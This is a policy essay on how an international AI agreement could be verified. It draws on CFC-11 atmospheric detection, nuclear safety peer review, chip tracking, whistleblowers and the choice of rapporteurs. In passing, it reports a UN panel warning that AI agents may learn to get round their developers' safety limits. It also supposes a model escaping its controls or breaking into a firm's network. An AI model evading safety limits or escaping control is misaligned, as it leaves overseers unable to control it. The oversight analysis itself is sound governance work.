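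After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR wrote that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". METR (2025) had received both the redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic, so the warning was about less cooperative developers, and an international agreement has to work for them too.

In the example agreement, the secretariat would assign evaluators from an approved list for three-year terms. Developers would pay a fee into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators. A developer could ask for a replacement because of a conflict of interest or a security lapse, but a panel of parties would decide, and the old evaluator would stay until the new one arrived. The panel should exclude the developer's host state.

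Host states will want a say in who enters their most sensitive laboratories, particularly if the evaluator is foreign. The International Atomic Energy Agency lets a state refuse an individual inspector, but its board can consider repeated refusals that impede inspections. A similar rule would let a host state reject an evaluator it distrusts without letting it reject every evaluator.

### When a party refuses

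The parties need to agree on the consequences of refusal before anyone refuses. Otherwise delegates will be negotiating the consequences for a particular government, and its allies will be inclined to accept its reasons for refusing.

A party should face consequences for refusing to give an examiner secure access to its records, not for refusing to publish them. In the worked example, 48 of the 80 compliant parties kept their records from the public, and the examiner would learn nothing from punishing them. Only eight of the 80 refused to let an examiner see the records. Automatically finding a party in breach for refusing access would still be unfair to those eight, who made up about three in ten of the parties that refused it.

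A better rule would escalate in steps. The refusing party would have 14 days to offer another way of proving the same fact, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If it offered nothing that satisfied the evaluator, the record would read "compliance not shown" and give the party's reason. The next year's examination would begin with that item, and the party could not report it as a commitment met. If it still refused in the second year, the other parties could treat the developer's models as unevaluated, and those that control access to a market could decide whether to admit the models.

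The evaluation commitment has a built-in sanction, because a developer that shuts the evaluator out never gets the report it needs to lawfully release or use the model. Incident reports and training notices have no such sanction, because the event has already happened by the time an examiner asks for the records.

A host state could still cite national security to withhold all its evidence. The agreement probably has to allow that exception, since the four host states would not join without it. But each use should require a minister's signature and be listed in the public part of the report with the commitment it affects. Other governments might well accept one such claim from Host State A in five years, but if it claimed the exception for all seven of its models, they would have no basis for recording that it had complied.

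## Adding evidence that the reviewed party does not control

An examiner could read every record that Host State A and its developers showed her and not learn of Developer C's eighth model, because it would not be in any of them. The parties to the ozone treaty had a similar problem with an industrial gas and learned of it only because scientists were measuring the air.

### How air measurements exposed hidden CFC-11 production

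CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam and refrigeration, destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol, states agreed to end its production by 2010, and the production they reported had been close to zero since 2006. If those reports were right, the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster as the stock in old foam ran down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found instead that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Working back from concentrations at remote measuring stations, they estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016.

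The researchers then looked for explanations other than new production. Changes in high-altitude winds could account for at most half of the apparent increase in CFC-11 emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and in simulations it grew only when emissions did. To explain the increase, old foam would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier, which seemed improbable. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 had begun to arrive together with other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

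Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located much of the global rise in emissions. They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which sample the air often enough to detect passing pollution, and combined the readings with computer models of how wind carries gases. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. That increase was at least 40–60% of the global rise. They found no significant increase anywhere else, but many regions have no station close enough to detect one. The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already suggested that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source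 of new CFC emissions*.

The treaty's parties responded cautiously. In November 2018, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, they asked their expert panels to report on the emissions and their possible sources, and asked every party to disclose any possible breach. They did not name a country. A year later, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any party that learned it had exceeded its limit to explain the circumstances, and told the scientists to identify gaps in air monitoring.

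China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties (HVACR News, *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*). The ministry's inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production. But global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, 2021). Emissions from eastern China fell from about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to 5,000 in 2019 (factsheet from the US atmospheric agency, NOAA, 2021). The fall came before the pandemic, and Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused it.

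Montzka told CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, that the treaty "appears to have passed" a major test. But the first paper came five years after the rise began. By 2020, unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 still stored in products, mostly foam, from which it will leak for years. Nobody has identified where the rest of the extra emissions came from.

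The parties have had less success with HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. In 2024 they noted with concern that the amount in the air was still well above what their own reports implied (UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/3*). The discrepancy was among the more contentious items at their 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), and was still a concern when they met in November 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In 2025 the parties also told the secretariat to keep evaluating sites for new monitoring stations (UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1*). Until there are enough stations, it will be hard to tell whose report is wrong, and every government can assume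 that the error is in another country's report.

Review of CFC-11 thus worked once outsiders could measure emissions without anyone's permission and trace them to a place. Training an AI model leaves no comparable evidence in the air over neighbouring countries, so an AI agreement would have to combine several weaker sources.

| Source | Which example commitment it bears on | How ready it is | What it misses |
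|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre tracking | Notice of training runs | Sales records and satellite images exist; chips that report their own location need better security | What the chips are doing |
| Inspection of sites and workloads | Notice of training runs; outside evaluation | Visits could begin at once; most technical checks need years of research | Undeclared sites |
| National intelligence | All three | In use | Whatever agencies fail to find or choose not to share |
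| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | All three | Could begin soon | Projects that few people know about |
| Incident data from victims | Incident reports | Victims have the data, but no common form | Incidents that harm nobody outside the developer |
| Outside model tests | Outside evaluation | Ready for released models | Models in internal use only |
| Shared scientific assessment | None directly; it helps the parties set thresholds | A UN panel is already publishing | The conduct of particular parties |

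### Tracking chips and checking what they do

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips could log their activity, separate devices could read the data that passes between chips, and sensors could compare a site's power use with the work its operator has declared. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the system may still work if one layer has a weakness.

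But the technical layers need substantial research before they could withstand a state determined to evade them. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements, less robust than any of the six layers.

For the example agreement, verifiers would first need to know where a large training run could take place. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure data centres by the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. They think a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one of about 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite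 difficult to find.

Under their assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations (the invented threshold for notice) would occupy 10,000 H100s for nearly four months or 100,000 for about 12 days. Outsiders could therefore probably find most sites large enough to complete such a run within a few months. They would find it harder to tell whether a site was training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues, but reasonable assurance would probably require inspectors or equipment inside the site.

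*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in, and chips sold before tracking began would still have to be found.

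Verifiers could check what the chips are doing if the operator kept a register of every job. They would rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, then work out whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted data centre "a tall order". They estimate that developers could design and test a tamper-resistant processor to check the work of the chip beside it in under two years, and that it could be fitted to existing hardware. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of work.

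The invented agreement could work with less evidence than this. It allows large training runs and requires only notice of them, so a reviewer has to establish roughly when a run began and how big it was. Suppliers' records of chip deliveries and electricity use would often be enough to justify asking Host State A for an explanation. An agreement that banned such runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, would need far better evidence.

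### Staff, victims and released models

Someone who works on a hidden model knows more about it than a satellite could show. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research, so interviewers could realistically reach many of them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but uncertain to work, because success depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal they are. If 35 people knew about the eighth model and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 30%. If only ten knew, it would be about 10%.

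Those people also need somewhere safe to report. California's SB 53 protects staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The list does not include an international secretariat, so each host state in the example agreement would have to protect reports to the secretariat in its own law.

Incident reports can also often be checked against a victim's records. The firm whose computers Developer A's model broke into has its own logs and no reason to protect Developer A's account of the dates. Host states could require victims to file the same short form as developers. There would be no outside victim to file one if a model escaped its controls but never left the developer's own network.

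A government testing institute can also check an outside evaluation once the model is on sale. It can buy access like any customer, repeat some of the evaluator's tests and ask about any large difference. If a model is used only internally, verifiers would need the developer's cooperation and proof that they had tested the model its staff used. Secure computing environments could help by running only code that both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to do this against a well-resourced state.

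The UN's scientific panel on AI could help delegates interpret this evidence. On 21 September 2026 it published a report that discussed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The panel warned that AI agents may become able to understand their developers' safety limits and get round them. It recommended several layers of protection, including activity logs and a way to cut a system off, but did not predict that AI would end up seriously out of control. Delegates can use such a report to decide which safeguards to ask about, but not to establish whether Developer A had them.

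The parties to the Montreal Protocol got more from their scientists by asking specific questions with deadlines. An AI conference could do the same, for instance by asking whether 10²⁶ operations is still the right threshold. But the UN panel reviews existing research, so it could not have made new measurements, as Montzka's team did with its own instruments.

### Separate American and Chinese checks

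Intelligence agencies can look for all three kinds of breach without anyone's consent, but other countries can rarely check the agencies' findings. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it turned out to be wrong. Most of the 16 invented states without developers would be unable to check similar claims about Developer C.

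Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assume that the United States and China would trust neither each other nor a joint agency, so their draft agreement lets each verify separately. Like the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, it bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who may not remove data or storage devices. A joint technical body passes information about declared runs to both governments, which compare it with their own intelligence. Both governments may also interview researchers, possibly with an official from the researcher's home country present.

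American and Soviet negotiators used the same principle in their missile treaties, under which each side did its own checking. The principle would also help third countries, since a clean result is more convincing when a rival with strong reasons to object has accepted it. But the two governments would form the initial Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Because the Council approves challenge inspections, either government could probably block one aimed at itself. Both might also prefer to overlook small breaches, which other countries would have little means of noticing.

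The example agreement could adopt the pairing without the veto. When the secretariat sends an inspector to a data centre in Host State A, another host state could nominate a second inspector, and each would write a separate report. They would still be reading the same logs, so a false log could mislead both.

### When access reveals too much

Pairing rivals also worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it requires. A state must open itself up enough to convince others that it is complying, but the same access may show them how to attack or overtake it. Agreement is possible only if the least access that would convince the others is no more than the state can safely give. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined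 arms control among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had reason to fear that inspectors looking for weapons would also learn how to strike the regime.

In AI, the secrets worth exploiting include the model itself and the data centre's layout, which would help a saboteur. How much this matters depends on the commitment. To confirm that Host State A gave 30 days' notice of a training run, the other parties need only a date and an approximate size, so A is small. To confirm that Developer C has no eighth model, they would need to account for all its computing, and A may well exceed S.

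Outside measurement avoids the trade-off. The Gosan and Hateruma stations are outside China, and the scientists there learned only what Chinese factories released into the air. Where such measurement is impossible, better technology can raise S. A device that reported only whether a site's work matched its declaration would reveal much less than an inspector would, provided both sides trusted the device.

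Scher and colleagues would also allow less physical access and more automated checks at the most sensitive sites, such as military data centres. That might persuade generals to accept the agreement, but other parties could reasonably suspect those sites first, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the draft's commentary that treating sites differently may look unfair. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could hinder innovation and concentrate power, so they would restrict it to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the verification equipment.

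### The odds of finding a hidden model

Because every source misses something, the parties need to know how well several work together. Suppose, for illustration, that whistleblowers have a 30% chance of exposing Developer C's eighth model in any year, data-centre tracking 20% and foreign intelligence 15%. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three miss it in a year is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.476, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 52%. Over three years, the chance that all three miss it falls to 0.476³, or about 11%, and the chance of detection rises to 89%. In general, for three sources with yearly chances *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃*, the chance of detection within *n* years is 1 − [(1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)(1 − *p₃*)]ⁿ.

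Real channels are less independent of one another. An intelligence agency may rely on the same engineer who would otherwise have become a whistleblower, and it may study the same satellite images as the people who track data centres. A small, secretive project is harder to find through any channel, and if it goes unnoticed in the first year, it will probably go unnoticed in the second.

Suppose instead that none of the three channels can detect half of all hidden models, and that the other half are twice as easy to find, with yearly chances of 60%, 40% and 30%. The averages are still 30%, 20% and 15%, but the chance of detection falls to about 42% in the first year and reaches about 50% after three years, instead of 89%. More years of watching would barely improve it. The parties would do better to add a channel that fails for different reasons, such as chip sales records, than a second intelligence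 agency.

Channels also raise false alarms. If each channel wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers a year, and one developer in ten is hiding a model, then a developer flagged by at least one independent channel is actually hiding a model only about 29% of the time. Waiting for two channels to agree would raise that to about 64%, but the conference would then catch a hidden model in only about 12% of years. Host State A should therefore have to answer questions after a single flag, but the conference should need more evidence to find it in breach.

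### Bringing outside evidence into the conference

In the UN human rights review, delegates receive three documents about each country. The state writes a report of up to 20 pages. The UN human rights office compiles what UN bodies have recorded about the country in up to ten pages, and summarises information from other contributors, such as campaign groups, in up to ten more. The government does not control these last two documents, so they can cover subjects it leaves out of its own report.

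In the example agreement, the secretariat would compile the second document from evaluators' reports, other parties' incident notices, and data on chips and sites. The third would contain evidence from victims, researchers, journalists, whistleblowers and any government willing to share intelligence. For Host State A's review in 2029, it might include a letter from the firm that suffered the break-in, with logs showing that the first intrusion happened on 26 February, not 1 March.

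Contributors to the UN review usually have to write before the state's report is out, so they can't correct errors in it. The invented calendar should reverse this order. Host State A filed its report on 14 April. Outsiders would have until 5 May to respond to the public part, the state would have until 26 May to answer them, and delegates would get everything before they met in June.

The UN review also publishes contributors' submissions under their names, which suits campaign groups but could end an engineer's career. In the example agreement, two named secretariat officials would know a confidential source's identity and would not disclose it to any party, including the source's own government. The source would approve the wording of anything that left the officials' office. If a developer dismissed or sued someone for reporting in good faith, the host state would have to explain in its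 next report how it had responded.

Even with the name removed, a detailed allegation may identify its source if only 35 people know about the eighth model. The secretariat should then keep the allegation out of the documents and use it to decide where to look. Examiners already ask developers to account for their computing in randomly chosen weeks. They could add the weeks the source mentioned to these, and Developer C would not know that anyone had spoken.

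The accused also need protection, since most single alarms in the example above were false. The state and the developer should see the substance of every allegation in the third document and have their reply printed beside it at equal length, but they would have no right to learn who made the allegation. An allegation too vague to answer without knowing the source should not count towards a finding. A government that offers intelligence should have to include something others can check, such as a location and a date. No one should raise a new accusation at the meeting.

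The UN Environment Programme already runs a notice-and-reply system for methane. It uses satellites to spot large leaks and alerts the government and the company responsible. By November 2026 this had led to confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). The programme also tracks response rates. Thirteen countries had answered at least 80% of major alerts, and nine of them had answered every one. The secretariat could publish the response rate for each host state. If Host State A had not answered the victim's letter by 26 May, delegates would receive the letter with the space for the reply left blank.

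## Appointing rapporteurs and running the examination

If that space is blank, someone at the June meeting has to ask Host State A why, and someone has to record the answer. In most review systems, a rapporteur does the writing and much of the preparation. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the most useful system to study because its parties are in much the same position as governments would be with AI. Operators run the dangerous technology, governments regulate the operators, and an accident can harm people in other countries.

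### Why nuclear states chose peer review

The Convention came out of the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Since 1960, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been able to send safety inspectors to certain projects it had helped, but according to Washington's *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997), it never made an uninvited safety inspection. In 1976 it changed "inspections" in its rules to "safety missions", which it generally runs by invitation.

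When governments negotiated the Convention in the early 1990s, those with few or no nuclear plants mostly wanted mandatory controls run by the IAEA. Regulators, nuclear engineers and governments with large nuclear programmes wanted a system based on incentives. Some opponents of international standards argued that plants differ too much in design for one set of rules. Others feared that a common standard would be only as strict as everybody could accept and would undermine stricter national ones.

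The countries with large nuclear programmes prevailed. They argued that a state's "enlightened self-interest" in safety would achieve more than outside control, because regulators would want the approval of other regulators. The preamble to the Convention on Nuclear Safety therefore calls it "this incentive Convention", according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). Washington compares this approach to peer review in science, where a researcher with poor data can lose promotions and grants. A regulator that does badly in a review in Vienna loses some standing among its colleagues, but they don't control its budget.

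The parties' position has changed little since. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the article on the design and construction of plants. A diplomatic conference considered it in 2015 but adopted a declaration of principles instead. In the example agreement, the four host states would probably take the same side as the large nuclear powers did, and the other sixteen could not make the agreement work without them.

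### The steps of a nuclear safety review

Each review begins long before the meeting.

| Time before the meeting | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 months | The parties elect officers and divide themselves into country groups |
| 7.5 months | Each party files its national report |
| 4 months | Deadline for written questions to other parties |
| 2 months | Each group's coordinator circulates an analysis of the questions |
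| 1.5 months | The officers of all groups meet to agree on a common approach |
| 1 month | Deadline for written answers |
| 2 weeks | Each group's rapporteur circulates a draft review of each country |
| First week of the meeting | The groups examine their members and agree on the final text of each review |
| Second week | Rapporteurs report to all the parties, who adopt a summary report |

The parties chose to divide the work by country, and each group reads the whole of its members' reports. They had also considered dividing it by subject, so that one group would read every country's section on, say, emergency planning. In 2026 there were seven groups of 14 parties. Under guidelines the parties revised in 2025, the secretariat sorts the parties into four categories by the size of their nuclear programmes. A random draw then spreads each category across the groups, and the draw starts again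 if three of the seven largest programmes end up in the same group.

*Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (CNSC, 2026), a presentation by Canada's nuclear regulator, lists the United States and China in the same group. Each was therefore entitled to question the other and had to agree to the text of the other's review. An AI agreement would need the same two governments to do something very similar.

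A group session begins with a short presentation by the reviewed party, whose regulator should lead its delegation. Plant operators can also attend, and Canada's delegation included staff from three power companies. The party then answers the written questions, the other members ask follow-up questions, and the group works through the rapporteur's draft until the members reach consensus. Because the reviewed party is a member of the group, it can in principle block any sentence about itself.

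Any party may send written questions about any other party's report. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Rules of Procedure and Financial Rules* (2025) let a party that has done so by the deadline speak when a group other than its own examines that report. Other parties from outside the group may only watch. Outside experts and campaign groups may attend only as part of a government's delegation. The debates are confidential and nobody may record the group sessions, so the rapporteur's text is the main record.

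### What the rapporteur does

Governments nominate candidates a month before the organisational meeting, where the parties elect one rapporteur for each group. They should choose people for their expertise, impartiality and availability. Rapporteurs cannot serve in their own country's group and should have no personal or national interest in any country in the group they serve. The term lasts until the next organisational meeting, usually about three years, so a rapporteur normally serves at only one review meeting.

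Before the meeting, the rapporteur reads the coordinator's analysis and every national report in the group, then drafts a review of each country. During the sessions, the rapporteur takes notes, marks what the group wants to praise or follow up next time, and finalises the reviews. Afterwards, the rapporteur summarises the results for all the parties. In 2026, each rapporteur drafted about 12 reviews, and the average group had about 780 written questions to deal with.

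Under the guidelines, a rapporteur should write good English, summarise quickly, be tactful and be willing to work late. The 2025 revision adds that they should be able to edit the text on a word processor while the group discusses it. Candidates should also know safety standards and regulatory practice well enough to recognise the important parts of a discussion. The listed duties do not include demanding documents, visiting plants or reaching conclusions that the group does not share.

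The revision also changed what each country review should contain. The previous version, the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), required reviews to include points of agreement and disagreement and to highlight any areas of concern. The 2025 list of suggested contents mentions neither. Rapporteurs should still report disagreements to the final plenary, but a government that loses an argument in the group can no longer count on the written review to record it. But the new version invites all the parties to comment on the drafts, which should make weak ones easier to catch.

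### The April 2026 meeting

The Convention on Nuclear Safety's summary report gives unusually full figures on who did what.

| Part of the review | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Parties to the Convention | 98 |
| Attended the meeting | 87, of which 79 presented their reports |
| Filed no national report | 13 |
| Filed late | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,481 |
| Answers | 5,246 on time, 156 late, 79 never given |
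| National reports public on the IAEA's website at the opening | 12 |

None of the 13 parties that filed nothing has a nuclear power plant, so the gaps did less harm than one would expect from their number. But China was one of those that filed late, and Bangladesh, which is building its first plants, was one of three parties that did not respond to their questions. Parties answered nearly 96% of all questions on time, a high rate for a system without penalties.

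Only 65 parties asked questions. They averaged 84 each, but Ukraine asked 276 and Canada 254. Most of the parties that asked none have no nuclear plants and presumably few people who could read a technical report on one. The sixteen invented states without AI developers would have the same difficulty reading reports on AI.

With 79 presentations split among seven groups over five days, each group had to hear two or three countries a day. According to the summary report, the parties coped well with the shortened sessions, but the Canadian regulator lists the reduced time among the changes that caused problems.

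The groups recorded 164 "challenges" and 57 "suggestions" (221 in total), and almost the same number of positive findings, with 22 "good practices" and 207 "areas of good performance" (229 in total). The official definition of a challenge covers any difficult issue for a party as well as a weakness that the party needs to fix, so a challenge is not necessarily a criticism.

Grading methods and results also varied between groups, according to the summary report, even though the parties had introduced checklists to make praise more consistent. The number of good practices credited to a country may therefore depend partly on which group it is drawn into. A small team could help correct this by reading all seven rapporteurs' drafts before the meeting and querying any that seem unusually strict or lenient.

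The Canadian regulator considers the peer review "not always robust", for example because parties sometimes draft their own challenges. The guidelines accept this and note that the reviewed party has often already identified the challenge. The practice can produce useful entries, since a regulator often knows its own weak points better than outsiders do, but it also lets a party choose a task it is about to finish.

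### How Sweden's old challenges became new ones

Sweden's review shows what a group produces. Sweden has six working reactors and aims to add capacity equal to ten large reactors by 2045. Its group had 14 members, including Russia, Hungary and the Netherlands. Five members, including Albania and Bolivia, had sent no written questions to anyone.

Sweden had two challenges from the previous meeting. It had to build up expertise at its regulator and nuclear companies before new construction began, and adapt its rules and licensing to new kinds of reactor. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026) records that the regulator grew from 315 employees at the end of 2023 to 394 at the end of 2025. The group closed the first challenge, but only "with respect to regulatory competences".

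The rest became a new challenge, which was for the government to adopt a national strategy on competence across the whole nuclear sector. The regulator had proposed a strategy on nuclear knowledge to the government in 2022, after IAEA missions in 2012 and 2022 made recommendations on the subject. The review's first page lists "2 out of 2" challenges as closed, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know that anything had carried over.

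The group also closed the challenge on licensing, although the government had sent its proposed changes to parliament only a month before the meeting, on 10 March 2026. Sweden's other new challenge is to find enough staff to license new reactors while still supervising the old ones. This is a sensible follow-up to its success in hiring, and it gives the next group something specific to ask about in 2029.

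Much of the evidence came from people who had visited Sweden. The review cites several missions by the IAEA and others by the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body. For example, an IAEA team at the Oskarshamn 3 reactor in 2024 found 12 areas for further improvement. Peer review in Vienna therefore relies on inspections that the state invited.

The group's explicit conclusions on compliance cover much less. It concluded that Sweden had complied with Article 5 by filing a report, with Article 24.1 by attending and with Article 20.3 by presenting the report and answering questions. Articles 6 to 19 contain the main safety duties, on matters such as the regulator's independence, emergency plans and plant design. The review describes Sweden's work on many of these subjects but does not conclude that Sweden complies with any of those articles. The group observed only that the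 national report "addresses compliance" with the 2015 principles.

Sweden may well comply with all its obligations, and nothing in the review suggests otherwise. According to the Canadian regulator, Canada's review concluded that the country had met its obligations. If Canada's group used the same wording as Sweden's, that conclusion was also about filing, attending and presenting.

An AI agreement should copy the way the group tracked open points from one review to the next, with each point's history beside its status. It should leave out the compliance paragraph, because Host State A could pass that paragraph's test while an unlisted eighth model was running on its territory.

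### A plant that two states claimed

Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since March 2022. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and 26 EU states said in a joint statement, *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), that Russia's 2026 national report claimed the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction. They condemned the claim and listed ten articles of the Convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from carrying out. For example, Ukraine's regulator could no longer enter the plant. Eleven other countries supported the statement.

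In the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government argued that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting. European regulators had prepared for the dispute by agreeing, in the *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026* (2026), to work with their governments towards a common position before the delegates met.

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked delegates to leave geopolitical disputes to other forums and keep to technical matters. That is good advice for most disputes, but in this case the occupation was the safety problem.

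In one sentence, the summary report says that an unnamed party could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on the plant, and refers readers to a separate report by the meeting's president. The guidelines say the summary should not name any party, and the text needed Russia's agreement because the parties adopt it by consensus. Even so, Euratom and its allies welcomed the mention. Canada reported that it and like-minded countries had also raised the issue in several groups and got their concerns into individual country reviews.

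AI will probably cause milder disputes of this kind, since a developer based in one state can train a model in another. If Developer C rented a data centre in Host State B, both host states might claim the training run, or each might leave it to the other. The example agreement should require the developer's home state to report on the model and the state where the data centre is located to report on the run, so that each can check the other. It should also specify that seizing a site by force does not change which state reports on it. Rapporteurs could then apply a rule instead of judging a claim to territory.

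### Other ways to choose examiners

Other systems give the examiners more independence than the nuclear one, or more to look at.

In the UN human rights review, three states chosen by lot from the Human Rights Council, known as the troika, serve as rapporteurs for each country. The reviewed state may ask for one of them to come from its own region and may have one replaced. The troika passes on written questions and helps prepare the report of the review session. The session lasts three and a half hours, and any UN member may speak. The recommendations belong to the states that made them, so the troika does not have to judge their merit.

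The Financial Action Task Force sends a team of assessors instead. Most are officials from other members with expertise in law, financial supervision or policing, and all must first take the task force's training course. They read the country's laws, spend at least two weeks there interviewing officials and banks, and propose ratings for both the rules and how well they work. Reviewers from outside the team then check the draft for quality and consistency, a check the nuclear groups lacked in 2026.

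Civil aviation has professional auditors. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national regulators but not airlines, which the regulators oversee. Its auditors use a standard list of questions to check whether a state has adequate aviation laws, qualified inspectors, a working licensing system and a way of resolving safety problems. ICAO publishes the result as a percentage.

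| System | Examiners | Strength | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | Groups of parties, with an elected rapporteur | Regulators question regulators about the whole national system | The reviewed party can block the text |
| UN human rights review | Three states drawn by lot | No government can choose all its examiners | A state drawn by lot may have no AI expertise |
| Financial Action Task Force | Trained officials from several countries | They visit, and test whether rules work in practice | Few governments have suitable officials to lend |
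| Civil aviation | Auditors using standard questions | Results are easy to compare | Detailed international standards for AI do not yet exist |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes copying the aviation model. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models. Other states could then refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to export specialised chips to them. This fits the invented agreement well, because its parties are states and the auditors would not need access to a developer's secrets. An audit of Host State A's regulator would quickly have shown that it could not confirm when training runs began. But the audit would not have uncovered the eighth model, because even a competent regulator can be deceived.

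In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposed a Forum on AI Risk and Resilience under the G20. The Financial Action Task Force began in a similar way, at a G7 summit in 1989. A forum of leading economies could recruit assessors from the governments with the most AI expertise, but most of the states affected by the results would have no part in choosing the assessors.

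### Choosing examiners for AI

State officials can speak for their governments, and a government is more likely to take criticism from another government than from a consultant. But few of the sixteen states without developers will have an official who can read an evaluator's report critically. Independent experts can, though nobody has to listen to them. The task force's solution seems best. Governments nominate people, who then take a common training course and work in a personal capacity. Some nominees could come from universities or testing institutes.

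A report by a single rapporteur from a friendly country would be too easy to dismiss. A report by two rapporteurs from rival blocs would be more convincing, especially if they agreed. But they could also block each other, so the rules must let them record two versions of a disputed sentence instead of negotiating one. In the example agreement, each host state would get one rapporteur from another host state, who would know the technology and have a reason to look for faults. The second rapporteur would come from a state without developers and would have no industry to protect.

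Two host states that examined each other might agree to go easy on each other. If the four drew lots and the only rule was that none could examine itself, three of the nine possible results would consist entirely of mutual pairs. These results are easy to exclude. If A and B belonged to one bloc and C and D to the other, A could examine D, D could examine B, B could examine C and C could examine A. Every host state would then have an examiner from the other bloc, and no two would examine each other.

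Rapporteurs should serve long enough to see what happened to the points they raised. The nuclear arrangement does not allow this, but a two-year term with yearly meetings would. One member of each pair should change every year, so that the other always remembers the previous examination.

Conflicts of interest will be difficult to manage. Washington found that the pool of nuclear safety experts was so small that most of them knew, or knew of, one another. The problem is probably worse for frontier AI, because many of the people who understand how developers train frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. A lifetime ban on anyone with such ties would exclude too many of them. A reasonable compromise would be to require rapporteurs to stay out of the industry for three years before the appointment and two years afterwards, with all earlier ties published.

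Security clearance is hardest to arrange for the rapporteur from a rival host state. Host State A would not accept a foreign government's assurance about its own official, and the official could hardly submit to vetting by Host State A. It is better to reduce what the rapporteurs need to see. They would read the confidential annex in a reading room at the secretariat and ask the assigned evaluator to look up any fact they needed from a developer's records.

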